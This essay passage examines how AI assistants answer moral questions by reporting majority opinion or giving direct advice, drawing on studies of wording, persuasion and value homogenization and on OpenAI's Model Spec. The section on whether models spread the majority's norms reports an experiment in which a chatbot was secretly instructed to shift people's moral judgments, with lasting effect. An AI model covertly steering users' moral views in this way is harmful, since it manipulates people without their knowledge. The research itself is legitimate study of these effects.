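An assistant can also answer a moral question by reporting what people think. Kuang and Bicchieri (2024), in *Language matters*, tested how such wording affects what people do. They gave 1,450 people ten tokens each and asked how many they would donate to charity. About 90 people saw each version of a message. Of those who read that people *should* donate all ten tokens, 29% did, compared with 12% of those who read that *most people think one should*. The plain instruction to donate all ten had the largest effect, at 35%, perhaps because participants took it as part of the rules of the game.

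Participants' comments suggest why the report of opinion had less effect. Across all the messages that reported opinions, 20% of readers called the message vague or uninformative, compared with 7% for the direct messages. Some wanted to know whose opinions were being reported, or whether those people actually donated. The same questions are worth asking when an assistant says "most people think". The direct wording had a drawback, since 31% of those who read "should" said they felt coerced.

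The wording made no clear difference in a second experiment, where participants decided how much money to return to someone who had trusted them with it. Most people already feel obliged to return a fair share, so a message may add little. Neither experiment tested base rates, because "most people think one should donate" describes people's opinions rather than how many of them donate.

How often models use *should* matters if the word affects readers more than a report of opinion does. Hart's team counted seven expressions of obligation, including *must*, *should* and *have to*, in text written by people and by models. One collection contained requests for personal advice and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. People used these expressions about 48 times per 10,000 words in replies to the advice requests and 51 times in replies to the forum posts.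 All eleven models used them less often, between 13 and 34 times.

The gap varies by word. The next table gives averages for two other collections, one of stories drawn from news articles and one of answers to questions.

| Uses per 10,000 words | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| *should* | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| *have to* | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| *need to* | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| *must* | 2.5 | 3.4 |

So it is only partly true that models avoid the language of obligation. They used *must* slightly more often than people did in these two collections, but less often in fiction. Hart's team suggests that models have learned the style of formal writing, where *must* fits better than *have to*. Training as an assistant may also make models less likely to tell people what to do.

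Word counts cannot show what models write in place of the seven expressions. "You could talk to her first" gives advice without using any of them, so the gap is not evidence that models replace advice with base rates. The counts also include uses of *must* that express a conclusion, as in "You must be exhausted". Nobody has tested whether readers feel less obliged when a model uses fewer of these expressions.

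### Do models spread the majority's norms?

Conversations with chatbots can change people's moral judgments, but the experiments so far have tested persuasion. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale and discuss them with chatbots. The researchers secretly instructed one chatbot to make people more lenient about acts they had rated above 5 and stricter about those they had rated below 5. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings did not change significantly after conversations with a neutral chatbot.

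The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their judgment of a moral dilemma after reading a model's counterargument. The study didn't compare the model's arguments with a person's, so it doesn't show that models are especially persuasive. In both experiments, the model argued for a position, whereas an assistant that says "most people do it" may not be arguing for one.

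Some researchers fear that models make people's values more alike. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) describes the concern that models reinforce dominant norms and push others aside. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that models exaggerate whatever is most common in their training text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse, the nurse was by default a woman in love with a man. Even when a story began with a nurse and "his partner", the model sometimes contrived a plot in which the nurse was a woman. This is evidence that a model's stories can overrepresent the usual case, but the study did not test whether they affected readers' beliefs.

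The evidence that users converge is mostly about style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that people who write with a model's help tend to produce similar prose. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) offers a mathematical model of how this could happen. Writers may converge on one norm or keep separate ones, depending on whether they share a language model or have personalised versions, and on whether their writing affects the language model's later behaviour. Values might spread in the same way, but people may resist a moral opinion more than a phrase, which they can adopt without noticing.

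A simple calculation shows what the fear about base rates would require. Suppose 10% of fathers would take a year of leave, 40% of them ask an assistant first, and 25% of those who ask give up after hearing that few fathers do it. The share who take a year then falls to

10% × (1 − 0.4 × 0.25) = 9%

If later fathers respond the same way, the share stays at 9%. It would keep falling only if each lower figure discouraged more fathers than the last. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the two that matter most, which are how often assistants give such answers and how many fathers would give up as a result.

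### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to name the standard. "Under German law, yes" is hardly longer than "yes", and it lets a father in Denmark see that the answer doesn't apply to him. This is harder when the assistant doesn't know which standard the user follows. If it picks the one most users follow without saying so, it is again basing its answer on what is common.

Saying in separate sentences how common something is and whether it is permitted prevents the user from confusing the two. However, it makes the reply longer, and the frequency figure may still influence the user, as it did Deutchman's participants. An assistant could leave the figure out, but then a father who takes a year of leave may be surprised by his colleagues' reaction.

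A model can avoid guessing by asking which question the user means, but this adds a turn to the conversation and may be intrusive. Someone who asks about eating meat on Fridays may not want to tell a company her religion. An answer that begins "If you're a Catholic in England" gives her the information without making her reveal it, but this approach becomes unwieldy when the answer has to cover a dozen traditions.

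Users can also reword the question, for example to "Am I legally allowed to ...?" or "How many people ...?", but this helps only those who already know the original was ambiguous. Developers can add instructions or labelled examples to the prompt, but when Park and colleagues did this to stop models from identifying duties where there were none, one model began to miss real ones.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, supports several of these remedies. It treats misunderstanding a request as a risk, as when a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all of the user's files. To prevent such mistakes, OpenAI wants the assistant to consider what the user is trying to achieve and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. The company also prefers instructions that context can override, partly to avoid being paternalistic.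 That concern is also a reason not to lecture a mother who has asked for a statistic. According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a 2025 version also says that assistants should state their assumptions.

OpenAI asks for objectivity on contested questions. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the aim of representing significant viewpoints "without imposing an editorial stance". Direct answers are still allowed, since OpenAI's example of a good reply to "Do Black lives matter?" is a clear yes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. "Everyone does it, so it must be legal" relies on such a premise, namely that common practices are legal.

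An assistant could try to follow these guidelines and still give a base rate instead of an answer. The reply "Views differ, but most people think it's fine to read a teenager's messages" is factual and takes no side, but it would tell the mother who asked only how popular each opinion is, without helping her choose between them. She needs reasons, such as her son's claim to privacy, his age and any grounds for thinking he is in danger. OpenAI also acknowledges in the 2025 document that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes, so only tests of actual replies can show which kind of answer she would get.
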